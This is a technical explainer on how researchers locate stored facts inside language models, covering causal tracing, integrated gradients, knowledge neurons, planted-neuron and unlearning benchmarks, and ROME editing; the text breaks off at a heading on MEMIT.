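Causal tracing and attribution methods measure how much the answer to a particular prompt depends on each internal state or neuron. This makes them an obvious standard for checking a heuristic, although they don't always identify the same layers.

### Three runs of the same prompt

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, which compares three runs of the model to find the hidden states that matter for recalling a fact.

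1. **Clean run.** Give the model "The Space Needle is in the city of". Record every token's hidden state after every layer, and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** Give it the same prompt, but add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model loses most of its information about the subject, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer, overwrite the hidden state with its value from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the probability again.

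The restored run has to be repeated for every combination of token and layer. This prompt has nine tokens, because the model splits "Needle" in two, so a 28-layer model needs 252 restored runs. The result for each state is its tracing effect:

tracing effect = p(restored) − p(corrupted)

Dividing by the total damage gives a normalized version, which is 0 if restoring the state does nothing and 1 if it brings back the original probability:

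normalized effect = (p(restored) − p(corrupted)) / (p(clean) − p(corrupted))

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced the Space Needle prompt. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a drop of 0.922. If restoring one state in the corrupted run raised the probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.461 and the normalized effect would be 0.461/0.922, or 0.5. Restoring that state would therefore recover half of the probability lost to the noise.

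Some large effects are inevitable. The model computes its prediction from the last token's final hidden state, so restoring that state gives a normalized effect of 1 for every fact. Large effects are more informative at earlier tokens and layers.

### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single hidden state had a strong effect in two regions. The late site, in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, was unsurprising. The early site, a new discovery, is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which for the Space Needle is the second half of "Needle". Restoring a state there raised the probability most at layer 15 of 48, by an average of 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the drop caused by the noise.

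To find out which part of the layers was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLPs add to the residual stream, or only what attention adds. At the last subject token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

Another experiment restored a hidden state at the last subject token while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. The clean state in a low layer therefore helps only because the MLPs above it process it. Freezing attention instead produced no such gap. This is better evidence for the role of the middle MLPs than the peak itself, because it shows that the model needs their computation to get from the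 subject's name to the answer.

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at its last token, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They based an editing method, ROME, on this result. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, the peak of an average trace identifies a region of layers, and there is no single "right" layer within it to find with any statistic.

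### Noise, windows and averages

The results depend on the strength of the noise, which researchers choose. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the standard deviation of the token vectors. With noise of only one standard deviation, the answer's probability hardly fell, so there was too little damage for a restored state to repair. Other kinds of strong noise gave smaller effects but a similar pattern. Noise levels also differ between papers. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues list 0.025, while Hase and colleagues, who worked mainly with that model, list 0.094. Strong noise also produces vectors that don't correspond to any word, so a trace may partly reflect how the model handles meaningless input.

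The results for MLPs also depend on how many layers are restored at once. Restoring a single MLP's output generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored a window of ten consecutive layers. Their MLP peak "at layer 17" comes from restoring layers 13 to 22. The window can also create a peak, because part of it falls outside the network near either end. The value for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4. When Hase and colleagues used smaller windows in GPT-J, many of the peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and from layer 24 towards layer 28.

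Individual facts also differ a lot from the average. Meng and colleagues found that the decisive token for the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters was "Mitsubishi", and that "Electric" hardly mattered. For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the decisive token was "Madame". The model may not know this fact at all, since it could guess a place in France from the French title.

In GPT-2 XL, choosing the best window of MLP layers for each text raised the answer's probability to 23.6% on average, while using the best single location for all texts raised it to only 15.0%. Some of this difference comes from picking the highest of many noisy values, but it also suggests that the best location varies between facts. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many peaks at layers 1 to 3 and 16 to 20, well away from the average early site. They defined a trace as concentrated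 if at most three other layers reach half the peak effect. Only 74 of the facts (11%) met this definition, and for the rest a single peak layer leaves out most of the trace.

### Carrying information and storing it

Causal tracing restores hidden states, but the model stores facts in its weights. Because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added, restoring the state after layer 15 could bring back the answer even if layer 15's own weights contributed nothing. Restoring MLP outputs narrows the search somewhat, but an MLP can also transform information already in its input.

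Hase and colleagues therefore interpret causal tracing as showing where the model's representations carry a fact during a forward pass. This is a form of causal localization, but it applies to states, so a claim about weights needs further argument. The experiment with frozen MLPs provides part of that argument by showing that the middle MLPs' computation is needed, but it doesn't show which weights in those MLPs are specific to the Space Needle.

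Tracing also misses any component whose activation is the same in the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose a neuron raises the scores of all American cities whenever a prompt ends in "city of". Noise on the subject doesn't change its activation, so restoring it has no effect, even though the model might not answer "Seattle" without it.

### How the peak moves between models

Meng and colleagues found an early site in GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX too, although the peak layers differed. In both models, attention in the first layers also had a clear effect at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues thought this might mean that attention stores more of the facts in these models. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found the same effect in GPT-J but argued that early attention probably combines the pieces of a name into one subject. Its experiments with frozen components suggest that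 early attention isn't an important step in recalling facts about the subject.

The peak varies more in recent models. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced 100 CounterFact prompts in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. They restored one hidden state at a time and reported the normalized effect at the last subject token.

| Model | Layers | Usable prompts (base, instruct) | Peak layer (base, instruct) | Peak effect (base, instruct) |
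|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 62, 58 | 4, 4 | 0.283, 0.338 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 52, 51 | 11, 12 | 0.340, 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 48, 41 | 8, 14 | 0.831, 1.115 |

Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B have the same number of layers, but the peak is at layer 4 in Llama and at layer 11 or 12 in OLMo. A rule such as "facts are in the middle layers" would therefore fail for Llama, at least by this measure.

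The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B's effects are high over a wide range of layers, although Kwon and colleagues describe it as having the sharpest concentration of facts. In the instruct version, every layer from 8 to 17 has an effect of about 0.7 or more. The peak appears to move from layer 8 in the base model to layer 14 in the instruct model, but this is mostly a change in ranking among the layers in that range. Layer 14 already had an effect of 0.695 in the base model, and layer 8 still had 0.808 in the instruct model.

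An average effect of 1.115 is also suspicious, because it means restoring one state in a corrupted run often made the answer more likely than in the clean run. The normalization may be partly responsible. Kwon and colleagues kept every prompt where noise lowered the answer's probability by more than 0.01. If that probability is 0.030 in the clean run, 0.015 in the corrupted run and 0.045 in the restored run, the normalized effect is 2, although all three probabilities are tiny. A few such prompts can considerably raise an average over 41 prompts. The comparison between models is also imperfect because each model had a different set of usable prompts.

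### Rules peak in more than one place

The peak also depends on the kind of knowledge. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They expressed each rule as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance. For example, the rule for the geometric mean of two numbers has the formula √(ab), and an instance is that the geometric mean of 4 and 9 is 6.

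| Model | Peak for formulas and descriptions | Peak for instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Layers 2–4 | Layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | Layers 3–5 | Layers 12–14 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Layers 7–9 | Layers 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model organizes different forms of a rule in different layers. But a worked instance requires arithmetic as well as knowledge of the rule, so the later peak may show where the model calculates the answer. The 1,000 samples for each form also include repeated prompts from the 200 rules, so the evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. Even so, the difference between forms appears in all four models, so a rule is unlikely to have one location that a trace would find regardless of the prompt's wording.

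### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

Causal tracing usually works with whole hidden states or layers. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual neurons in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in blanks. Let P(z) be the probability of the right answer when neuron i's activation is z, and let hᵢ be its normal activation. The neuron's integrated-gradients score is

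score(i) = hᵢ × ∫₀¹ P′(αhᵢ) dα

where P′ is the gradient of P. The integral adds up the gradients as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. If only this neuron changes, the result is simply P(hᵢ) − P(0), the probability the model would lose if the neuron were switched off. For example, if the answer has a probability of 0.9 at the neuron's normal activation and 0.3 when the activation is zero, the score is 0.6. The gradient at the normal activation might be close to zero, because increasing the activation further wouldn't help, so a single gradient could miss the neuron completely.

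Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps. Doing this separately for each of BERT's roughly 37,000 neurons would be slow, but scaling all the neurons in a layer together gives their gradients in one backward pass per step. The scores then add up to the effect of switching off the whole layer, but a single score no longer exactly equals the effect of switching off its neuron. Dai and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, which suggests that they used this shortcut.

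A neuron with a high score might respond to the wording of the prompt and not to the fact. To filter out such neurons, they used several phrasings of each fact:

1. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
2. Of these, keep the neurons that appear for more than 70% of the prompts.
3. For each relation, raise or lower the 70% threshold until its facts have between two and five neurons on average.

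"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" calls the remaining neurons knowledge neurons. Each fact had 4.13 of them on average, mostly in BERT's top layers. The last step guarantees an average between two and five, so this number isn't evidence that a fact takes up about four neurons.

The interventions are more informative. Setting the activations of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31.17%. Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's vector from these neurons' value vectors and adding a multiple of the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

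For comparison, they ran the same selection procedure using each neuron's raw activation as its score, which is about the simplest unsupervised heuristic possible.

| | Integrated gradients | Raw activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
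| Change in answer's probability when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on text expressing the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons with high raw activation were almost as active on random text as on text about the fact. They resemble neuron A in the earlier example, which had the same activation on every input. Even two facts with different relations shared nearly half of these neurons. This is direct evidence against using activation size to find facts, at least in BERT. Variance might do better because it would exclude neurons that are always active, but Dai and colleagues didn't test it.

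The knowledge neurons weren't entirely specific to single facts either. Two facts with the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared more than a quarter of their neurons. Some of the shared neurons probably help with capitals in general and don't store any particular one.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. They used sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" must agree with a plural noun. They found two main neurons in BERT, one for "this" and "that" and one for "these" and "those". They found the plural neuron with every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing it also made other plural words, such as "several" and "various", less likely.

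Grammar was about as localized as facts by the usual measures. Narrowing the search to two to five neurons took similar thresholds for both, and the neurons were in the same top layers. Being in the top layers is therefore not evidence that a neuron stores factual knowledge.

The effects were also too small to control the model's output. Suppressing the number neurons changed probabilities noticeably, but it overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and others, in which the success rate of edits to knowledge neurons ranged from 1.66% for GPT-J to 47.86% for T5-XL. Both extremes come from the CounterFact dataset.

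Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Their evidence is that suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English grammar allows "scattered rioting", but "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to follow word frequencies as well as the grammatical rule. They also repeated causal tracing on grammatical sentences and found no clear separation between an early and a late site. They report that many factual traces don't show one either.

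Their conclusion about knowledge is stronger than the experiments support. Integrated gradients finds neurons that affect a chosen prediction, so it should find grammar neurons when the prediction depends on grammar. It can still find neurons that matter for facts. But the results undermine the inference from "a few neurons have high scores" to "these neurons store the fact", because some neuron will always have the highest score and a handful will always be above the threshold.

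The method remains in use. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a variant of integrated gradients as its baseline because this variant located knowledge neurons more precisely than the alternatives, although the paper argues that features are a better unit than neurons.

### Neurons that write the answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no gradients. Let x be the residual stream just before a neuron's contribution hᵢvᵢ. As in the logit lens, one converts x directly into next-token probabilities, then does the same for x + hᵢvᵢ:

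score(i) = log p(answer | x + hᵢvᵢ) − log p(answer | x)

If a neuron raises the answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.04, its score is log 2, or about 0.69. Computing the score takes one forward pass but requires knowing the answer, so the method isn't unsupervised.

To compare this score with others, the researchers set the parameters of the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons for each question to zero, then measured the probability the model gave to the right answer. The questions asked for languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months.

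| Score used to choose the ten neurons | Needs the answer | GPT2-large | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons removed | – | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log-probability | Yes | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Activation divided by the answer's rank in the value vector | Yes | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Length of value vector | No | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Size of activation | No | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Contribution score (activation × length) | No | 8.1% | 22.6% |

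None of the three unsupervised scores found neurons that the answer depended on. Removing the neurons with the highest contribution scores even made the right answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that neurons with large activations often promote competing words. This result is a serious problem for the contribution score, which did better than chance at finding memorized passages that researchers had planted. But a planted passage is a whole sequence of words, while these questions have one-word answers, and removing ten neurons is a very small intervention. The table also doesn't show whether the neurons picked by the more successful scores matter only for this answer, because all the measurements are of the right answer.

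The highest-scoring neurons in Llama-7B were in the deeper half of the model, at about layers 17 to 31. Yu and Ananiadou call these "value neurons" because they add the answer directly. They then looked for "query neurons", whose contributions to the residual stream have a large dot product with a value neuron's key and therefore help activate it. In their account, MLP neurons in shallow and middle layers activate attention neurons in middle and deep layers, which activate the deep MLP neurons that promote the answer. Intervening on 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons was enough to affect predictions significantly.

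### Why sound methods can point to different layers

Causal tracing identified important MLPs near layer 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, while Dai and colleagues found their neurons near the top of BERT, and Yu and Ananiadou found theirs in the deeper half of Llama-7B. The models differ, but the methods would probably point to different layers even in the same model, because they measure different things.

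The methods differ in which tokens they examine. Dai and colleagues scored only neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so they could not have found an early site at the subject's last token. The methods also differ in whether they count indirect effects. Causal tracing runs the rest of the network after restoring a state, so an early state gets a high score if later layers turn it into the answer. Yu and Ananiadou's score converts the residual stream into probabilities immediately, so it misses anything that later layers still have to process.

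In a simple hypothetical circuit for recalling that the Space Needle is in Seattle, the MLP in layer 10 adds a vector d at the last token of "Needle". This vector has no direct effect on the score for "Seattle". Attention copies d to the end of the prompt, where a neuron in layer 25 has a key that matches d and a value vector that promotes "Seattle".

| Measurement | MLP in layer 10, at "Needle" | Neuron in layer 25, at the end |
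|---|---|---|
| Restoring its output after corruption | Recovers the answer | Recovers the answer |
| Immediate increase in log-probability | Zero | Large |
| Setting its output to zero | Removes the answer | Removes the answer |

Causal tracing would show both an early and a late site, and a researcher who expected the late one would report the early one, layer 10, as the discovery. The direct score would find only layer 25, but neither result would be wrong.

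It is still unclear which layer stores the fact. If d means "located in Seattle", the neuron in layer 25 probably responds to every landmark in the city, and the link between the Space Needle and Seattle is in layer 10. If d only identifies the Space Needle, the link is in layer 25. All the measurements in the table are the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires testing other subjects, for example by checking whether another Seattle landmark activates the same neuron. A heuristic that ranked layer 10 highest would agree with the early site in the trace, and one that ranked layer 25 highest would agree with the direct score, but neither agreement would show that the heuristic had found where the model stores the fact.

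## Tests on facts planted in known weights

Agreement between two methods doesn't prove where a trained model stores a fact, but researchers can test a method by planting a fact in known weights and checking whether the method finds them. Chang and colleagues ran this test on five methods, including one unsupervised heuristic, the contribution score.

### Planting a sentence

They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. One of them introduces the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. For each sentence they did the following:

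1. Take a fresh copy of the pretrained model and pick 1% of its value vectors at random (0.1% in a second version of the test).
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the average loss per token is below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each correct token.
3. Ask each method to pick the same percentage of neurons in every layer.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the planted neurons that the method picked.

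In GPT-2 small, 1% of the neurons is about 370. A method that finds 37 of them has a recall of 10%, while picking 370 neurons at random would find about four.

Three of the methods score neurons individually: the contribution score, integrated gradients, and zero-out, which removes one neuron at a time and records how much the loss on the sentence increases.

The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks and score all the neurons jointly. They multiply each activation hᵢ by a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and train only the mask. Slimming minimizes

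loss on the sentence + λ(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …)

The second term pushes every mask value towards zero, so high values should remain only where the model needs the neuron to reproduce the sentence. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Slimming tends to leave many values between 0 and 1, although each neuron is eventually either kept or removed. Hard Concrete adds randomness during training and uses a different penalty, which together push most values close to 0 or 1.

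### How many planted neurons each method found

This table shows recall, in percent, when each method picks as many neurons as the experimenters planted. Zero-out was too slow to run on the largest model.

| Method | GPT-2 small, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | GPT-2 small, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 36.8 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 39.9 | 58.9 | 48.5 |
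| Zero-out | 24.9 | – | 54.1 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 12.8 | 53.5 | 29.3 |
| Contribution score | 3.0 | 7.9 | 11.1 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With 1% of neurons planted, the contribution score is better than chance but far behind the masks. With 0.1% planted in Pythia-6.9B, it finds about 180 of the roughly 520 planted neurons, while random picks would find fewer than one. It beats integrated gradients in that model and in Pythia-2.8B (21.6% to 18.0%), but not in either GPT-2 model.

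Every method has higher recall when fewer vectors hold the sentence. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the information is more concentrated. In Pythia-6.9B, 1% of the value vectors is more than 5,000, probably more than a single sentence needs, so a recall of 100% may be impossible.

The results also depend on telling each method how many neurons to pick per layer. When the methods ranked all the neurons together, they favoured the bottom layers and picked hardly any neurons near the top. The contribution score's recall in Pythia-6.9B then fell from 34.0% to 21.2% with 0.1% planted, and from 7.9% to 4.1% with 1% planted. Someone searching for a real fact doesn't know how it is spread across the layers, so the lower figures are probably more realistic.

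### Does the score find the sentence or the training?

It is a little surprising that the contribution score works at all. The experimenters chose the planted neurons at random, so before the extra training these neurons scored no higher than the others on average. The training didn't change any keys either, so the first layer's activations on the sentence are the same as before. Activations in later layers can change, but only because earlier layers' outputs change, and those outputs reach planted and unplanted neurons alike.

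But the value vectors did change, and the score includes their length. Suppose neuron B from the earlier example is one of the planted neurons. Its activation on the text about the Space Needle is 4, and its value vector starts with length 1. If training adds a vector of length 0.75 at right angles to the original, the new length is √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25. B's contribution on that text rises from 4 to 5, while its activation stays the same.

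This may explain much of the contribution score's success, including its higher recall with 0.1% planted, since each vector has to change more when fewer vectors hold the sentence. Training might also have made the early planted neurons activate the later ones more strongly, which would raise the score without any change in length. Chang and colleagues don't report the lengths before and after training. Recomputing the score with the original lengths would show how much of the recall depends on the change in length.

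If length is the main reason, the result is weak evidence about ordinary facts. Pretraining adjusts all the value vectors on a huge number of texts, so a long vector isn't a sign that a neuron stores one particular fact.

### Deleting text memorized in pretraining

Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on text that the models had memorized in ordinary training. For each Pythia model, they collected 500 passages from its training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage, the model could reproduce the next 48 almost word for word. For GPT-2 XL, they found 100 texts, mostly by hand, including poems, famous quotations, software licences and the signs of the zodiac in order.

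For each text, they removed the highest-scoring 0.1% or 0.5% of neurons in every layer except the first. They then measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost in predicting the text's tokens, and how many it lost on the other memorized texts. A good method should produce a large first number and a small second one. These are the results for 0.5%:

| Method | GPT-2 XL: target, others | Pythia-2.8B: target, others | Pythia-6.9B: target, others |
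|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1, 4.8 | 53.2, 10.5 | 57.7, 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8, 6.4 | 45.1, 7.0 | 48.7, 11.3 |
| Zero-out | 46.1, 4.8 | 25.9, 2.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8, 3.4 | 30.3, 2.1 | 32.3, 4.9 |
| Contribution score | 29.5, 4.7 | 25.5, 6.1 | 26.8, 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The models had originally predicted nearly every token of the target text correctly. Hard Concrete made Pythia-6.9B forget about 57.7% of it, which took roughly 2,500 neurons. The contribution score clearly finds neurons that matter for the text, but it erased the least in all three models and was the least selective. In Pythia-2.8B it erased about as much as zero-out but did more than twice the damage to other texts.

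Methods that erase more are likely to do more damage, so comparing them at a similar level of forgetting is fairer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 0.1% of neurons selected by Hard Concrete led to a drop of 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the other texts. With the contribution score, five times as many neurons had to be removed to erase slightly less of the target, and the damage to the other texts was about twice as large.

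Chang and colleagues write that their two tests rank the methods in the same order, which is true overall but not for the contribution score. In the Pythia models, the contribution score was better than integrated gradients at finding planted neurons when these were 0.1% of the total, but worse at erasing text memorized in pretraining. We would expect this if its success in the planting test came partly from longer value vectors.

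Even the best methods had trouble separating related texts. Removing the neurons identified for one postal address damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Hard Concrete also found a small set of neurons involved in both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Either the method picked the wrong neurons or the model uses the same neurons for both lists. The deletion test can't distinguish these explanations because nobody knows which neurons actually store each list.

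*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports similar side effects in TinyMem, a set of small models that *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) introduced for testing ways to remove memorized text. Removing neurons with Slimming, Hard Concrete or an activation score suppressed memorization but substantially reduced accuracy, particularly on mathematical tasks. All three methods failed on language models with backdoors, often leaving memorization at 100%.

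Unusual text is also easier to remove cleanly. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on children's stories and repeated 100 of the stories 128 times. In another version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Integrated gradients was very effective at finding the neurons to remove for the random strings, but it struggled with ordinary stories, and removing those stories did more general damage to the model. A method that does well on artificial strings may therefore do much worse on natural text.

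### Planted sentences and natural facts

Random placement makes the planting test fair, but pretraining doesn't place information at random. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) followed memorized passages through the training of several Pythia models. In Pythia-1B, the loss on these passages began to separate from the loss on comparable passages within the first 1% of training. Across the models, the lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting the passages. If memorized text is usually in the lower layers, the planting test penalizes methods for favouring those layers, even though doing so would help them in practice.

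Freezing the rest of the model also makes the planted sentence unusually easy to isolate. Ghosal and colleagues tried a form of planting during training, in which repeated stories could change only certain neurons and all other text could change only the remaining ones. As training went on, removing the neurons reserved for repeated stories increasingly harmed the model's predictions on new text, because the other neurons had adapted to their presence. This can't happen in Chang and colleagues' test because the other neurons never change after the sentence is planted. In a normally trained model, even a correct location may contain something that the rest of the model depends on.

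A memorized sentence is also different from a fact. The planting test checks only whether the model can continue one exact sentence from its first token, not whether it can answer a question about the Gamma variant or recognize the same information in other words. Chang and colleagues make this distinction, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025) describes the memory of a whole paragraph as distributed over many triggers, unlike knowledge of a single fact. Some of the neurons that help reproduce a sentence probably handle its grammar and word order. A heuristic could be good at finding those neurons and poor at finding the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, or the reverse.

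The way researchers plant information can also favour particular methods. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) made 12-layer models memorize wrong labels for some training examples, but let that task change only two layers. Swapping layers with those of a model trained on the correct labels identified one of those two layers almost every time, as did resetting and retraining layers. Using gradients, or classifiers trained on the hidden states, did so just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. Dankers and Titov warn that the two best methods may do worse on a normally trained model, because they work layer by layer, as the planting did. The same caution applies to masks over neurons when researchers planted a sentence neuron by neuron.

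### Newer benchmarks with known locations

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) address several of these problems in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the last two layers and a few other parts. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change all the weights. The details are close to facts in the usual sense, with a person, a relation such as "email address" and the address itself, and the benchmark includes reworded questions. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, neither model learned enough of the details to be usable.

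The benchmark tests unlearning methods, which change a model so that it no longer produces certain knowledge. Each weight gets a score based on how the method changed it. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a random planted weight scores higher than a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which choose particular parts of the model to change, both had an AUC of 0.500. SimNPO, which trains the model against the unwanted answers without first choosing a location, reached 0.515. A method given the planted weights' locations reached 0.915. Results were almost the same for the other details and the larger model.

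These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem against methods that select whole components. LACUNA scatters the planted weights individually, so nearly every neuron in the layers it uses has about the same share of them. A method that ranks neurons gives all of a neuron's weights the same rank, so its AUC would be about 0.5 even if it were excellent at finding facts in normal models. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting the details in whole neurons and attention heads, and the models memorized them about equally well. They chose scattered weights because this works for any architecture, but planting the details in whole components would be more useful for testing neuron heuristics.

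A classifier that tried to recognize the planted weights without knowing the facts, by looking for shifts in the distribution of weights, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.485, compared with 0.438 for guessing. Planting therefore left little trace that the classifier could detect. This is the closest any of these benchmarks comes to testing a weight statistic, although it didn't involve singular values.

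Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, used LACUNA to compare ways of choosing which value vectors an unlearning method may change. Each score was the amount the model forgot minus the damage to its other abilities. Choosing vectors by activation scored 6.17 with one unlearning objective and 1.59 with another, compared with 5.11 and 1.04 for random choice. But activation can't have done better by finding the planted weights, since those are spread almost evenly over the value vectors. A more likely reason is that training changes the value vectors of active neurons faster, the mechanism Kim and colleagues proposed for knowledge entropy. On questions about invented authors, where the location of the facts wasn't controlled, choosing by activation did worse than random choice with both objectives.

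In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its original weights or in LoRA matrices, which are small additions that can be trained while the original weights stay fixed. A localization score distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. But unlearning worked better in the place where the fact was stored for only 17 of 36 facts, mostly because unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36, regardless of where the fact was stored. Which weights are changed can therefore matter more for unlearning than where the fact is stored, but the experiment compared only two options, and one was nearly always better, so it can't show how often this is true inside an ordinary model.

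None of these benchmarks measures how well entropy, activation variance or singular values recover a known location. *MIB* (2025) also compares methods on models with known structure, but it tests how well they find circuits, the connected components that carry out a task, not stored facts. The contribution score therefore seems to be the only unsupervised heuristic with published recall figures for planted neurons.

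Chang and colleagues' test would have to change before it could be used to evaluate the other statistics. Variance and knowledge entropy ignore value vectors, so they would probably be close to chance at finding neurons whose keys never changed. Statistics for whole layers, such as matrix entropy and effective rank, couldn't single out a layer, because every layer contains about the same share of planted neurons. A fair test would have to train keys as well as value vectors, place different facts in different layers, and continue training on ordinary text so that the planted weights don't stand out as the only ones that changed.

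## Whether causal tracing predicts where edits succeed

If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit should work best at the layer with the largest tracing effect. Meng and colleagues assumed this when they designed their editing method, ROME. Hase and colleagues tested the assumption one fact at a time and found almost no relationship between a layer's tracing effect and the success of an edit there. Their conclusion holds up fairly well, although their most striking number is weaker evidence than it seems.

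### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one matrix in one layer. This is the MLP's output matrix W, whose columns are the value vectors. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that turns keys into values. A key here is the whole list of the layer's neuron activations, not one neuron's input weights as in the key-value reading described earlier. Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes three steps:

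1. Run the model on a few dozen short random texts, each followed by "The Space Needle". Record the layer's neuron activations at the subject's last token and average them. This average is the key k\*.
2. Use gradient descent to search for a vector v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. The search also penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the landmark doesn't turn into something else. No weights change yet.
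3. Change W so that it turns k\* into v\*, with as little effect as possible on its outputs for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

W(new) = W + Λuᵀ

u = C⁻¹k\*

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (u · k\*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activation vectors from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives Wk\* + Λ(u · k\*), which equals v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (u · k)/(u · k\*) times the change made for the Space Needle.

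Suppose a layer has two neurons whose squared activations average 4 and 1, and the product of their activations averages zero. If k\* is (1, 1), then u is (0.25, 1) and u · k\* is 1.25. A text that activates only the first neuron, with k = (1, 0), gets 20% of the change, and one that activates only the second gets 80%. Without C, both would get 50%. The edit therefore works mainly through the neuron that other texts use less. The diagonal of C is the list of activation energies, so ROME uses an unsupervised statistic, but only to limit side effects after someone has chosen the layer.

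*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the released code didn't implement this equation, because it used the key inconsistently. This is why a single edit occasionally disabled the whole model. With the equation implemented correctly, the weight changes in those cases were orders of magnitude smaller.

### How MEMIT spreads the change

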